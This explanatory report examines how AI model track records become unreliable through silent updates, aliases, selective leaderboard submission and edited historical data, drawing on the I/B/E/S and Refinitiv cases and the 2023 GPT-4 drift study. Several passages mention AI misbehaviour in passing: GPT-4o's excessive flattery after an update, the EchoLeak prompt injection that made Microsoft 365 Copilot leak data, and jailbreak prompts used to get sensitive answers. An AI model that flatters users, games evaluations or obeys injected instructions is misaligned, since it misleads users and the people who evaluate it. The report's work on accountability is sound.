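# Silent Model Updates and Revised Leaderboard Records: How AI Track Records Become Unreliable and How to Protect Them

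## What a trustworthy track record requires

An AI system's track record is the dated history of its outputs and results, which people use to judge how far to trust the system. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, build up such records quickly. Companies and researchers publish the models' scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), leaderboards rank the models, and safety testers report what the models will and will not do.

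A track record lets people infer that a model that did well last spring will probably do well next week. That inference depends on the model staying the same, but many leading models run on their makers' computers, and the makers can alter a model without changing its name. A record can also mislead because someone edited its old entries, as researchers discovered in a database of stock analysts' recommendations, or because bad results were never recorded.

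### Who relies on the record

Developers use track records to choose which model to build on. A company might compare two models at reading invoices, pick the better one and write its software around how that model behaves. If the model later changes, the software can break even though nobody at the company touched it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that researchers and regulators also rely on models staying the same. Researchers want to repeat experiments, and regulators check a system once and then assume that the provider keeps serving what they checked.

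Repeating an experiment is already hard. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. The researchers found only five of the 18 usable and fully reproduced none of them. Two seemed partly reproducible, and three did not seem reproducible at all. Changed models can explain only part of this, since incomplete material ruled out the other 13 and a language model's answers vary even when the model stays the same.

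Sometimes the tested models are no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study whose measurements ended on June 11, 2026. The provider retired a first batch of the models on June 16, and by August 17 ten of the fifteen were gone. The study's raw outputs survive, so others can reread the old answers, but they cannot get new ones from the retired models.

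*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside evaluation of developers' systems and verification of their safety claims, with access to non-public information. An audit describes the system as it was when examined, and outsiders mostly cannot check whether it still describes the product months later. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reviewed the public documents of nine AI companies. Seven published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and not every figure in its report came from that version. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report.

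OpenAI's forty-page report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Programmers can request a version called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI did not specify which dated version produced the results. In Abraham and Bucknall's study, one person did the scoring from public material, so the zero reflects only what companies disclose. They may well record internally which version produced which results.

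Investigators need accurate records to work out what caused an accident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that every incident report name the exact model and system version, and that developers keep a log of changes to both. Without this information, an investigator cannot tell whether a recent update introduced a fault or the fault was already there. One of the paper's cases is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. The public notices omit the logs and change history needed to determine why the assistant followed the instructions and whether Microsoft's fix was adequate. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) calls for organizational records too, including design changes after release and how staff approved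 them.

### Identity, integrity and completeness

A record has to meet three requirements before it can carry this weight:

- *Identity:* each entry refers to one known system.
- *Integrity:* past entries stay as they first were.
- *Completeness:* unfavorable results go in along with the favorable ones.

Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions about whether it will rain and gets six right, for a score of 60%. Someone then deletes two of the four wrong predictions, which raises the score to 6 out of 8, or 75%. The forecaster is no better at predicting rain, but every remaining entry still records a real prediction and its result correctly, so a reader who arrives after the deletion has no reason to be suspicious.

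That is a failure of integrity. The US standards agency NIST defines *data integrity* as the property that nobody has altered the data "in an unauthorized manner" since its creation, transmission or storage. This definition is too weak for a track record, because the party with the authority to edit is often the party whose score is at stake, and an authorized edit can do just as much damage. If the forecaster accidentally wrote "dry", the keeper can still correct the error by adding a dated note beside the entry and leaving the original legible. The result is an as-was record, which shows what people entered at the time.

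The record can also mislead customers if all ten calls stay unaltered but the forecaster changes. The firm that sells the forecasts might hire a newcomer who works under the old name and gets 4 of the next 10 calls right. On the newcomer's first day, customers would see the previous forecaster's 60% score. Ten calls later, they would see 10 out of 20, or 50%, which is neither forecaster's accuracy.

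The firm could instead have five forecasters make ten calls each in private, and publish only the best set. Say that all five are equally good, right 60% of the time in the long run, and that each call is independent of the rest. A single forecaster then has about a 16.7% chance of getting 8 or more right by luck. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

$$1-(1-0.167)^5 \approx 0.60.$$

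So more than half the time, the firm can advertise a score of 80% or better for a person whose real rate is 60%, even though every published call is genuine. This is selective submission, and AI developers have done it on leaderboards by testing many private versions of a model and publishing the best.

A forecaster can reach the same 75% by deleting a wrong call or by never entering it, but outsiders need different evidence to detect each. Anyone who copied the record before a deletion can compare that copy with the current version. No outsider has a copy of a call that was never entered, so exposing the omission requires a separate count of how many calls the forecaster made.

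### From a name to an answer

A forecaster is one person, but an AI model's answer comes from a chain of parts, and the name on the record may cover only some of them. Suppose a program sends customer complaints to a model and asks whether each is urgent.

The program sends the complaint to an endpoint, which is an address plus a model name. One example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation is the address `v1/responses` with the model name `gpt-6-astra`. The provider's software then looks up the name, which may refer to a snapshot or be an alias. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. An alias, such as gpt-4o, is a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot over time. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classifies reliance on an alias as a programming defect, because the program's behavior can change without any edit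 to the program. At the time of *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o had three dated snapshots, and the provider could have changed which one the alias pointed to with each release.

The format of a model's name is a poor guide to whether the model behind it can change. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a fixed snapshot. OpenAI lists the undated gpt-6-astra as that model's default snapshot. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count.

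Next, a router passes the request to a machine. The provider or the program's developer may put a system prompt in front of the complaint: standing instructions, such as a request for short answers, that accompany every message. The whole text then reaches the model's weights, the numbers that define the model and that training set. From the text and the weights the machine calculates a score for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of one. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Chauvin and colleagues give the usual rule for the probability of token *i*:

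$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z* is a token's score and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. If the only possible tokens were "urgent", with a score of 2, and "routine", with a score of 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the share of "urgent" answers from 73% to 88% without changing the model's weights.

A safety classifier may check the answer for harmful content and block it before it reaches the user's program. The reply usually includes a model name, but that name is the provider's own claim.

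The serving stack is everything in this chain except the weights: the system prompt, settings, software, hardware and routing. Anthropic promises fixed weights for a given model name, but warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling software can change, occasionally causing minor differences in behavior. How much of the chain an entry has to identify depends on the claim. A company measuring how often a product refuses customers' requests needs to know which filters were running. A scientist who wants to credit a result to the weights has to separate their effect from that of the filters and the hidden prompt. Michaelov and colleagues argue that outsiders can't reliably do this with a closed model.

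Even an unchanged system gives varying answers to the same input. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, the output probabilities fluctuated around an average. One reason is that requests a machine processes together affect one another. It therefore takes repeated measurement, rather than a single odd answer, to establish behavior drift, which is a measured change over time in how a named model answers the same inputs. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports that several GPT models' results on a materials-science task varied substantially over 18 months, and advises researchers to give exact version names and dates.

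*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) has a fuller list for evaluators: endpoint, version, date of access, sampling settings, tools, the number of queries allowed and any excluded cases. Listing the excluded cases helps with completeness, and most of the other items help with identity. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that the organization running the system keep enough records to reconstruct what was live at a given moment, including prompts and safety layers. An outside researcher's notes have a more limited use, but Michaelov and colleagues think an approximate version and a date at least help later readers see when they should not assume the same behavior.

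### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

Nobody could alter a tamper-proof record, but security engineers mostly treat that standard as an aspiration. NIST's *Tamper resistant* entry describes a weaker standard, covering processes that make alteration difficult, costly or both. A tamper-evident record may be easy to alter, but the alteration leaves a sign, just as opening a sealed medicine bottle breaks the seal. That sign is often enough for a track record, because the reader mainly needs to know whether a reported score of 75% is the original score.

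In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that nobody can trust the keeper of the log. Auditors challenge the keeper to prove that individual entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. A forecaster who had deleted two predictions would fail this check. But the log would still accept a new forecaster's predictions under the old forecaster's name, and it offers no protection against a forecaster leaving predictions out from the start.

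### Error, undisclosed change and falsification

A broken seal shows that a record was changed, but not why. If a forecaster with 6 correct predictions out of 10 erases two misses, the record becomes 6 out of 8. A clerk who accidentally drops the same two lines while copying the record produces the same result without falsifying anything.

The US health department's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which applies to research supported by the Public Health Service, covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism but not "honest error or differences of opinion" (quoted in Report on Research Compliance, 2024). A finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk. The rule doesn't cover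 most commercial model updates, but its distinction between misconduct and honest error is useful for them too. For example, a clerk who keeps using copying software despite knowing that it drops lines is no longer making an honest error.

A silent update is a change to the weights or serving stack that the provider does not tell users about when it takes effect. The provider can make such a change without altering an old entry in the track record or making a false statement. It does make a false statement if it promised a fixed snapshot and then swapped it, or if it knowingly advertises the old system's score as the new one's.

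It is hard for outsiders to tell why an AI system's behavior changed. xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts on the social network X three times in 2025. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the explanations were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third. Users could see the strange answers, but they would have needed the company's internal records to check those explanations.

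Silent changes make a track record unreliable even when they improve the model. Many do, such as fixes for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. If the newcomer in the forecasting firm gets 8 calls in 10 right, customers are better off, but the recorded 60% is still someone else's score. Similarly, a tester who found a weakness in March and cannot find it in June does not know whether the provider fixed it or the first result was a fluke.

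Providers also do not always know in advance whether a change is an improvement. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with changes that "had looked beneficial individually", in the company's words. The updated model flattered users excessively, and Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI.

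## Analyst recommendations: a financial database whose past changed

Stock analysts at brokerage firms recommend buying, holding or selling shares, and investors judge the analysts by how those recommendations work out. I/B/E/S (the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System) is a standard database of these recommendations, and in the 2000s it belonged to the data company Thomson Financial. Brokerages sent Thomson their analysts' recommendations, and Thomson recorded each one as a number from 1 ("strong buy") to 5 ("strong sell"). Ritter (2008), in *Forensic Finance*, lists money managers, regulators and academics among the database's users. Some used it to measure individual analysts' track records, and hundreds of research papers drew on it.

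Three finance professors were using I/B/E/S for another project when they noticed that their copies of the database disagreed. The copies dated from different times but covered the same years, so an analyst's recommendation from 1997, for example, should have been the same in each. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) describes how much the copies differed and what effects the differences had.

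### Seven copies of the same history

The researchers gathered seven downloads of the entire US recommendation history, taken roughly once a year between 2000 and 2007. Every download began on October 29, 1993 and ran to a cutoff shortly before someone downloaded it. To compare two of them, the researchers matched entries by brokerage firm, company ticker and date. They ignored anything in the later download that was dated after the earlier one's cutoff, so new recommendations could not count as changes to old ones. They sorted the remaining differences into four types:

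- *Alteration:* the entry is in both downloads but with a different recommendation, such as a "hold" that used to be a "buy".
- *Deletion:* the entry is only in the earlier download.
- *Addition:* the entry is only in the later download, although its date falls in the period that both cover.
- *Anonymization:* the earlier download names the analyst and the later one does not.

Ljungqvist and colleagues found changes in every comparison:

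| Downloads compared | Entries in the earlier one | Altered | Deleted | Added | Names removed | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 and 2001 | 222,694 | 2,241 | 13,049 | 8,647 | 179 | 10.8% |
| 2001 and 2002 | 266,619 | 493 | 13,302 | 8,661 | 17 | 8.4% |
| 2002 and 2003 | 280,567 | 8,973 | 4,318 | 18,471 | 5,000 | 13.1% |
| 2003 and 2004 | 332,145 | 2,411 | 3,965 | 33,335 | 18,059 | 17.4% |
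| 2004 and 2005 | 450,225 | 1,589 | 92,244 | 3,208 | 541 | 21.7% |
| 2005 and 2007 | 414,881 | 121 | 4,535 | 1,892 | 32 | 1.6% |

Each percentage is the number of changes, including additions, divided by the number of entries in the earlier download. The researchers counted 15,828 alterations, 131,413 deletions, 74,214 additions and 23,838 removed names in total (the yearly figures for names add up to 23,828). These totals count events, so an entry that disappeared one year and returned the next is counted twice.

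Two copies that disagree could both be wrong, so the researchers also needed a reference version. Thomson regarded the 2007 download as clean, except for old recommendations it had restated on a new scale at some brokerages' request. The researchers reversed those restatements to produce the adjusted 2007 data. Between 10% and 30% of the entries in each earlier download needed correcting to match it.

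The adjusted data are the best available record of what analysts recommended, but they depend on Thomson's own cleanup and lack the histories of some brokerages that had asked Thomson to withdraw their data.

### Which entries changed

The affected entries became more pessimistic between the 2002 and 2003 downloads, whereas random errors should have left them about as optimistic as before. Their average recommendation moved from 1.98, roughly a "buy", to 2.28, on a scale where lower numbers are more optimistic. The deleted entries, which averaged 1.63, were more optimistic than the added ones, which averaged 2.45. Someone who used the 2003 download would therefore have thought analysts more cautious during the stock market boom than someone who used the 2002 download.

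That looks like a cleanup of embarrassing advice, but not all the later comparisons fit. The changes made the history look less optimistic in four of the six and more optimistic in the other two.

The changes were also concentrated among certain analysts and firms. Analysts whom the magazine *Institutional Investor* had ranked as "all-stars" wrote 13.3% of the recommendations in the 2001 download, but 23.1% of those that had changed by the next one. Twelve mostly large firms that US regulators had penalized over their research in the Global Settlement accounted for 23.2% of all recommendations and 44.2% of the changed ones. By the 2004 download the pattern had reversed, and all-stars wrote 11.5% of the recommendations but only 0.4% of those that then changed. This is probably because most of these changes came from a bulk removal of computer-generated recommendations, which no all-star had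 written.

A steadier pattern was that bold recommendations were overrepresented among the entries that needed correcting in all six earlier downloads. A recommendation counted as bold if it was at least one notch away from the average of other analysts' recent recommendations on the same stock. In the 2002 download, for example, bold recommendations made up 30.4% of all entries and 37.3% of the faulty ones. This matters for track records because analysts who depart from the crowd have the most to gain or lose in reputation.

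A non-random pattern can arise by accident. If a clerk mistakenly deleted every "sell" recommendation from one large brokerage, the missing entries would all come from the same firm and the same end of the scale. Many would also be bold, since few analysts recommended selling.

### What the changes did to research results

Ljungqvist and colleagues ran three standard kinds of test from research on analysts on different downloads covering the same time periods. One measures how share prices respond when an analyst upgrades a stock, for instance from "hold" to "buy". From the day before an upgrade to the day after, the average return was 2.30% in the 2004 download and 3.02% in the adjusted 2007 data. For downgrades, the figures were −3.79% and −4.72%. The 2004 download therefore understated how much the market reacts to analysts.

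In an appendix, the researchers traced this gap by building hypothetical versions of the 2004 download, each with one type of change undone. Removing the entries that Thomson later deleted made the gap statistically insignificant. Most of those entries came from eight quantitative research groups, which generate recommendations by algorithm and which Thomson said it had included by mistake. The difference between 2.30% and 3.02% therefore mostly reflects entries that should not have been in the database, rather than altered versions of genuine recommendations. Other gaps had different causes; in the same test on the 2000 download, adding back missing entries closed 85% of the gap in upgrade returns.

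The errors also changed the apparent profit from following analysts' advice. The researchers simulated buying each upgraded stock at the close of trading on the day of the upgrade and holding it for up to two weeks. For the period after the Nasdaq's peak on March 10, 2000, this strategy earned an average of 0.191% a day in the adjusted data and 0.159% in the 2004 download. The difference was about 9.1% a year after controlling for market movements and other standard factors. The two versions did not differ significantly for the years before the peak, so a researcher who checked only the 1990s could have concluded that the data were fine.

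A second test used the consensus, the average recommendation for a stock. The simulated investor bought the stocks whose consensus had improved most and bet against those whose consensus had worsened most. The 2003, 2004 and 2005 downloads overstated the strategy's returns for the years before 2001 by 7.1% to 7.8%.

The remaining test bears most directly on track records, because it asks whether analysts who did well in the past go on doing well. Every January and July, the researchers ranked analysts by the returns on their upgrades and downgrades over the previous six months, and divided them into fifths. They then measured how the top and bottom fifths did over the next six months:

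$$\text{persistence spread}=\bar r_{\text{top fifth}}-\bar r_{\text{bottom fifth}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average return over the five trading days around each recommendation, minus the return on similar stocks. If past success were pure luck, the spread would be about zero. It was 3.079% in the 2002 download and 2.556% in the adjusted data for the same period, so the faulty data inflated the apparent persistence of skill by 20.5%. Five of the six earlier downloads gave a larger spread than the adjusted data, and the difference was statistically significant in three of them.

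The results generally kept their direction. Prices still rose after upgrades and fell after downgrades, and successful analysts still tended to stay successful. Ljungqvist and colleagues took some comfort from this, but they had tried only three kinds of test and could not say how many other published findings would hold up. The effects did change in size, which also matters to someone deciding whether to pay for an analyst's advice.

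### The dispute with Thomson

The researchers' first draft, which WatersTechnology's *Academics to Revise Report on 'Missing' Thomson Data* dates to August 2006, was narrower and more pointed than the published paper. It compared only two snapshots, from 2002 and 2004, and dealt only with removed analyst names, of which it found nearly 20,000. According to the abstract, reproduced in the blog post *revisionist revisions at ibes* (2006), "buy" recommendations that later lost their analyst's name had been followed by returns up to 11 percentage points a year lower than those of untouched ones. The abstract also reported that analysts whose records looked better because of the removals had gone on to better careers than their abilities seemed to warrant.

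Some people read this as a cover-up. Klein (2006), in *Rewriting History?*, wrote that the records "were manipulated", but also quoted the draft's conclusion, which left open whether analysts were behind the changes.

A Thomson representative emailed the blog that had posted the abstract, saying the conclusions were wrong. The representative said the researchers had worked from an incomplete data set and that Thomson's master database still held every analyst's identity. After the company gave them new information, the researchers withdrew the draft and promised a revision.

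The objection had some merit, because the names survived inside Thomson and the 2007 download restored them. But customers had been working with files that lacked the names, so a fund manager assessing an analyst in 2004 could not use them.

A revised version of the paper appeared in February 2007. The abstract quoted in PJ Media's *REWRITING HISTORY?* shows that it still compared the 2002 and 2004 snapshots, but it now covered all four types of change. *Are Some Stock Analysts Rewriting History?* (2007) puts the new count at 55,000 changes and reports that the professors were careful not to allege wrongdoing, saying only that the changes were not random. Thomson's head of research, Mike Thompson, told Barron's that the professors "really did a hatchet job".

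Part of the argument was about who could get an entry changed. Analysts could view their records on a special Thomson website and ask for corrections. Thomson said its staff reviewed every request carefully, but a former Thomson executive disputed this. Brad Barber, a finance professor at the University of California, Davis, thought giving analysts any say in how the data was presented could only lead to bias.

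Another blog post, *More on I/B/E/S Revisions* (2007), highlighted a finding in the new draft that changes almost never affected brokerages that had since gone out of business. This seemed especially suspicious because only surviving firms had a reputation to protect. But they are also the only firms that adopt new rating scales and ask a data company to convert their old ratings, so the pattern fits an innocent explanation about equally well.

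Ritter writes that Thomson was reluctant to explain the changes at first but began to cooperate as attention grew and the researchers widened their analysis. In December 2006 it changed how it generated its files so that names should no longer drop out. In the spring of 2007 it found and fixed the main cause of the deletions. On May 22 it began giving confidential guidance about the problems, but only to clients who asked for it and signed a non-disclosure agreement. The comparison of seven downloads came later, since the last download runs to September 2007.

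### What went wrong inside the database

Thomson blamed most of the deletions and additions on a translation table. The company stored each recommendation in the brokerage's own words, and the table converted those words into a number whenever Thomson produced a file for its customers. When a brokerage changed its wording, a clerk was supposed to add a line to the table, but clerks sometimes typed over the old line instead. Suppose a brokerage switched from "market perform", which the table converted to a 3, to "mkt. performer". If a clerk typed over the old line, the software could no longer convert the brokerage's past "market perform" ratings, and they were all missing from the next file. The ratings returned if a clerk later restored the line.

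In September 2001, 1,716 "market perform" recommendations from a single brokerage disappeared in this way. Thomson restored them in November 2002, after noticing that thousands of entries were missing. It apparently did not tell subscribers. It had not found the cause, so entries kept disappearing for more than four years.

Analysts' names went missing because Thomson changed a separate table. It stored recommendations by brokerage, without the analyst's name, and filled in the name from a coverage table that listed the dates when each analyst followed each company. During 2003, Thomson tried to reconcile this table with data from First Call, a similar service that it also owned, and changed some of the dates. If an analyst had recommended a stock in June 1999 but the revised table had that analyst starting in July, the database no longer showed who made the recommendation. Thomson also tried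 to merge the records of analysts who had more than one identification code, and erased some analysts' entire coverage histories in the process.

Around 2002 many brokerages switched from four or five rating levels to just buy, hold or sell. Some asked Thomson to convert their entire history to the new scale so that past and present ratings would be comparable. According to Thomson, the vast majority of the alterations came from these requests. It estimated that its own mistakes in carrying them out caused about 20% of the alterations between 2002 and 2004.

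Even an authorized conversion hides what investors saw at the time if it replaces the old rating. If a "buy" from 1999 now appears as a "hold", a researcher will conclude that the analyst was more cautious than clients had reason to think in 1999.

These explanations come from the company whose product was at fault, and the researchers could not quote its report. But they account for much of the clustering, because an error in a translation table removes a whole rating level from one brokerage at a time. Ritter concluded that the changes appeared to come from sloppiness rather than an attempt to remove embarrassing recommendations. The published paper also describes the errors as inadvertent.

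Fixing the errors did not restore the ratings that brokerages had asked Thomson to convert. In response to the study, Thomson planned a separate version of the database that would undo the conversions. Ljungqvist and colleagues called this a true "as-was" database, and their adjusted 2007 data were their own version of it. Researchers who want comparable ratings can apply the new scale to an as-was record, but they cannot reliably recover the original ratings from converted ones, because several old levels may have become a single new one.

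### Earnings forecasts, 2009 and 2015

I/B/E/S also collects analysts' forecasts of company profits, and these records changed too. *Analysts' annual earnings forecasts and changes to the I/B/E/S database* (2021) compared the 2009 and 2015 versions of the file that lists individual forecasts, over the period both cover. It found 229,776 forecasts only in the 2009 version, 118,142 only in the 2015 version, and another 17,227 whose values differed between the two. Together these differences equal about 18.6% of the 2009 file.

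Analysts' forecasts for the same years appear more accurate and less biased in the 2015 version than in the 2009 version. The two versions also differ substantially on which companies met or just beat analysts' expectations, a group researchers often study for signs that managers manipulate their accounts. Estimates of how much an analyst's experience and the size of the brokerage affect accuracy changed by more than 30%.

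Much of the difference came from changes in which brokerages the file included. Eight brokerages with no forecasts in the 2009 version supplied 56% of the forecasts that were new in 2015. Such additions can change the average accuracy of analysts in 2003, for example, without altering any existing forecast. The twelve brokerages that had left accounted for only about 7% of the missing forecasts, so departures explain less of the difference.

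The same researchers checked the recommendations file again by comparing its 2008 and 2015 versions. Only 0.25% of entries had been deleted and 0.07% altered, while additions came to 4.38%. Thomson's repairs therefore seem to have held, but they had not made the forecasts stable. Thomson published notes on changes to the database, which listed the brokerages it had removed but not the ones it had added. Customers also could not get the deleted forecasts, so nobody could use the notes to reconstruct the earlier file.

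### Environmental and social scores at Refinitiv

The business that owned I/B/E/S later became part of Refinitiv, which also sells ESG scores. These rate companies from 0 to 100 on their environmental, social and governance record. Many investors use the scores to choose stocks, and a common question is whether companies with high scores go on to earn higher returns. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) found that the answer depended on when the researcher downloaded the data.

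They compared a download from September 2018 with one from September 2020, using scores for 2011 to 2017. Both versions had scores for the same 29,828 combinations of company and year. The median change was a fall of 18% in the overall score and 44% in the environmental score. The ranking of companies also changed. Only 70% of the scores in the top tenth of one version were also in the top tenth of the other.

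Berg and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted returns, with a regression of the form

$$\text{Return}_{i,t}=\beta\,\text{Score}_{i,t-1}+\gamma X_{i,t-1}+\delta_{\text{country}}+\delta_{\text{industry}}+\delta_{\text{year}}+\varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

The return on company *i*'s shares runs from July of one year to June of the next, and the score comes from the most recent financial year before that period. *X* stands for characteristics such as the company's size, debt and profits, the $\delta$ terms allow for differences between countries, industries and years, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains unexplained. The number of interest, $\beta$, measures how much higher returns were for each extra point of score.

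For the average of the environmental and social scores, $\beta$ was 0.001 in the original data (t-statistic 0.06) and 0.031 in the rewritten data (t-statistic 2.43). Researchers usually want a t-statistic of about 2 before they call an effect distinguishable from zero, so the link to returns appeared only after the rewriting. In the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher went with an extra 0.94 percentage points of return a year, which is large enough to matter.

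No investor could have earned that return by following the scores available at the time. Suppose a company scored 50 for 2014 and its shares then did well. In 2020, the provider raised the 2014 score to 65. A researcher testing the data in 2021 would see a high score followed by a strong return, but investors in 2015 would have seen only the 50.

Refinitiv described the change as an improvement to its method, which it introduced on April 6, 2020 and announced publicly on April 15. It had begun to weight each topic by its importance in a company's industry. To encourage disclosure, it also gave companies no points, instead of half a point, when they did not answer a yes-or-no question. Refinitiv applied the new rules to old years as well as new ones, much as some AI leaderboards recalculate old scores when their method changes.

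Berg and colleagues suspect a commercial motive. Investors pay for ESG scores, and providers compete partly on how well their scores predict returns. Companies whose shares had done well in a given year tended to have their environmental and social scores for that year revised upward relative to others, even after the researchers controlled for size and other characteristics. They found no such relationship for governance scores or the overall score. The pattern in the environmental and social scores suggests intent but does not establish it. If successful companies also disclose more, a rule that lowers scores for missing disclosures would favor them even if nobody had looked at share prices. Refinitiv published only general information about the new method, so outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

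The new method cannot explain all the changes, because scores also changed when Refinitiv had announced nothing. Between September 2018 and February 2020, before the new rules, only 85 of 29,658 overall scores stayed the same. Between February 9 and March 23, 2021, well after the new rules, 86% of the scores for 2011 to 2017 changed again. Most of these later changes were tiny, and at least 98% of the companies in each top or bottom group stayed there. Only 6% of companies had any change in their underlying data. Berg and colleagues see this as consistent with a commercial motive, since outsiders find it harder to check how a provider combines data than to check the data itself. A more ordinary explanation is also possible, because the scores rank companies against their peers, so one company's correction can shift many others' scores by a fraction of a point.

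Even so, Refinitiv had told customers in March 2020 that scores would become "definitive" after about three years and then stay fixed, even if someone corrected the underlying data. In February 2021 it extended the period to five years. Under either rule, the scores for 2011 to 2015 should have been settled, and the 86% is too large a share to have come from 2016 and 2017 alone.

On January 14, 2021, possibly in response to an earlier version of the study, Refinitiv introduced "point-in-time" data, which preserve the scores as they stood on past dates. Customers had to buy an additional subscription to get these data.

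### Why outsiders' copies mattered

Each discovery depended on someone having kept an old file. Nothing in the 2004 I/B/E/S download showed that 18,059 names from the previous download were missing, and the rewritten ESG scores looked as complete as the originals. The providers' own checks were not a reliable substitute. Thomson noticed missing entries in 2002 and restored them, but it found the cause only after three outsiders had published a comparison.

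Copies have to be frequent to catch temporary changes. A researcher who downloads the database each January will miss an entry that disappears in February and returns in October. Even frequent copies can't show what changed before the first one. It also helps if the holder can prove what a copy contains and when they made it. Thomson first responded that the professors had used the wrong files, and the professors had to withdraw their paper while they resolved the question. A cryptographic log could show that a copy is authentic, but not that its holder downloaded all the relevant files.

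Ljungqvist and colleagues advised researchers to stop reusing old I/B/E/S downloads because the newer data contained fewer errors. Researchers should still keep the old files, because without them nobody can check what the provider has corrected.

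## GPT-4 in 2023: the first widely noticed measurement of drift

Researchers found the changes in I/B/E/S by comparing old copies of the database with newer ones. Outsiders cannot download GPT-4, but they can put the same questions to an older and a newer version and compare the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, released on July 18, 2023. In the paper's best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers dropped from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months.

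The figure depended heavily on how the researchers had built the test, and two weeks after publishing it they revised it to a drop from 84% to 51%. The original figure had seemed to confirm what many users already suspected, that GPT-4 was getting worse.

### Two snapshots behind one name

OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), dated June 13, introduced the snapshots gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. Their predecessors were gpt-4-0314 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. The last four digits of each name give the month and day. Chen and colleagues referred only to "March" and "June" versions, but these four snapshots match that description.

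The plain names gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo were aliases, and OpenAI scheduled both to move to the June snapshots on June 27. A program that requested gpt-4 would have reached the March snapshot on June 26 and the June snapshot on June 28, with no change to its code. Developers who wanted the old behavior could still request gpt-4-0314. OpenAI had planned to retire that snapshot on September 13, 2023, but after complaints and other feedback promised to keep it until at least June 13, 2024.

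Developers who read the announcement knew two weeks ahead that the model would change, so the update was not silent for them, but they did not know how its answers to their own prompts would change. The announcement focused on a new feature that let the models call outside software. On July 20, OpenAI added that most of its measurements had improved but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", without naming the tasks. In *20th July 2023*, the software developer Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker and thought the lack of release notes might be the bigger story.

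The study compared two snapshots, so it measured how much the model changed when OpenAI moved the alias from one to the other. It could not show whether OpenAI had altered either snapshot after release, which the company said it does not do.

### The first four tasks

In the first task, the researchers gave the models 500 numbers, one at a time, and asked whether each was prime. They told the models to think step by step before answering "[Yes]" or "[No]". Asking for step-by-step reasoning, known as chain-of-thought prompting, often improves a model's answers because the model can build on the steps it has already written.

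The second task used 100 questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, such as a request to explain why women are inferior. The researchers read every response and judged whether it was a direct answer. The third task used the 50 newest "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website that automatically checks whether a program solves a problem. The researchers submitted the models' output to the site unedited.

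| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers: correct | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Programming: accepted by LeetCode | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

The fourth task was a set of 467 visual puzzles in which a model works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid. Both models improved by about two percentage points, though GPT-4 failed some puzzles it had solved in March.

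These results did not show a general decline. GPT-3.5 got much better at the prime number task, and GPT-4 became harder to misuse. When the researchers put the sensitive questions inside a popular jailbreak that asked the model to play an amoral chatbot, the later version of GPT-4 answered 31% of them directly, compared with 78% for the earlier version. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

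The press mostly reported the prime-number results. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem...*, wrote that GPT-4 had recognized 17077 as prime 97.6% of the times it was asked in March. The percentage actually covered 500 different numbers, and 17077 was only the paper's example.

### A test made only of primes

All 500 numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the correct answer to every question was therefore "yes". A model could have scored 100% by always answering "yes", without knowing any arithmetic.

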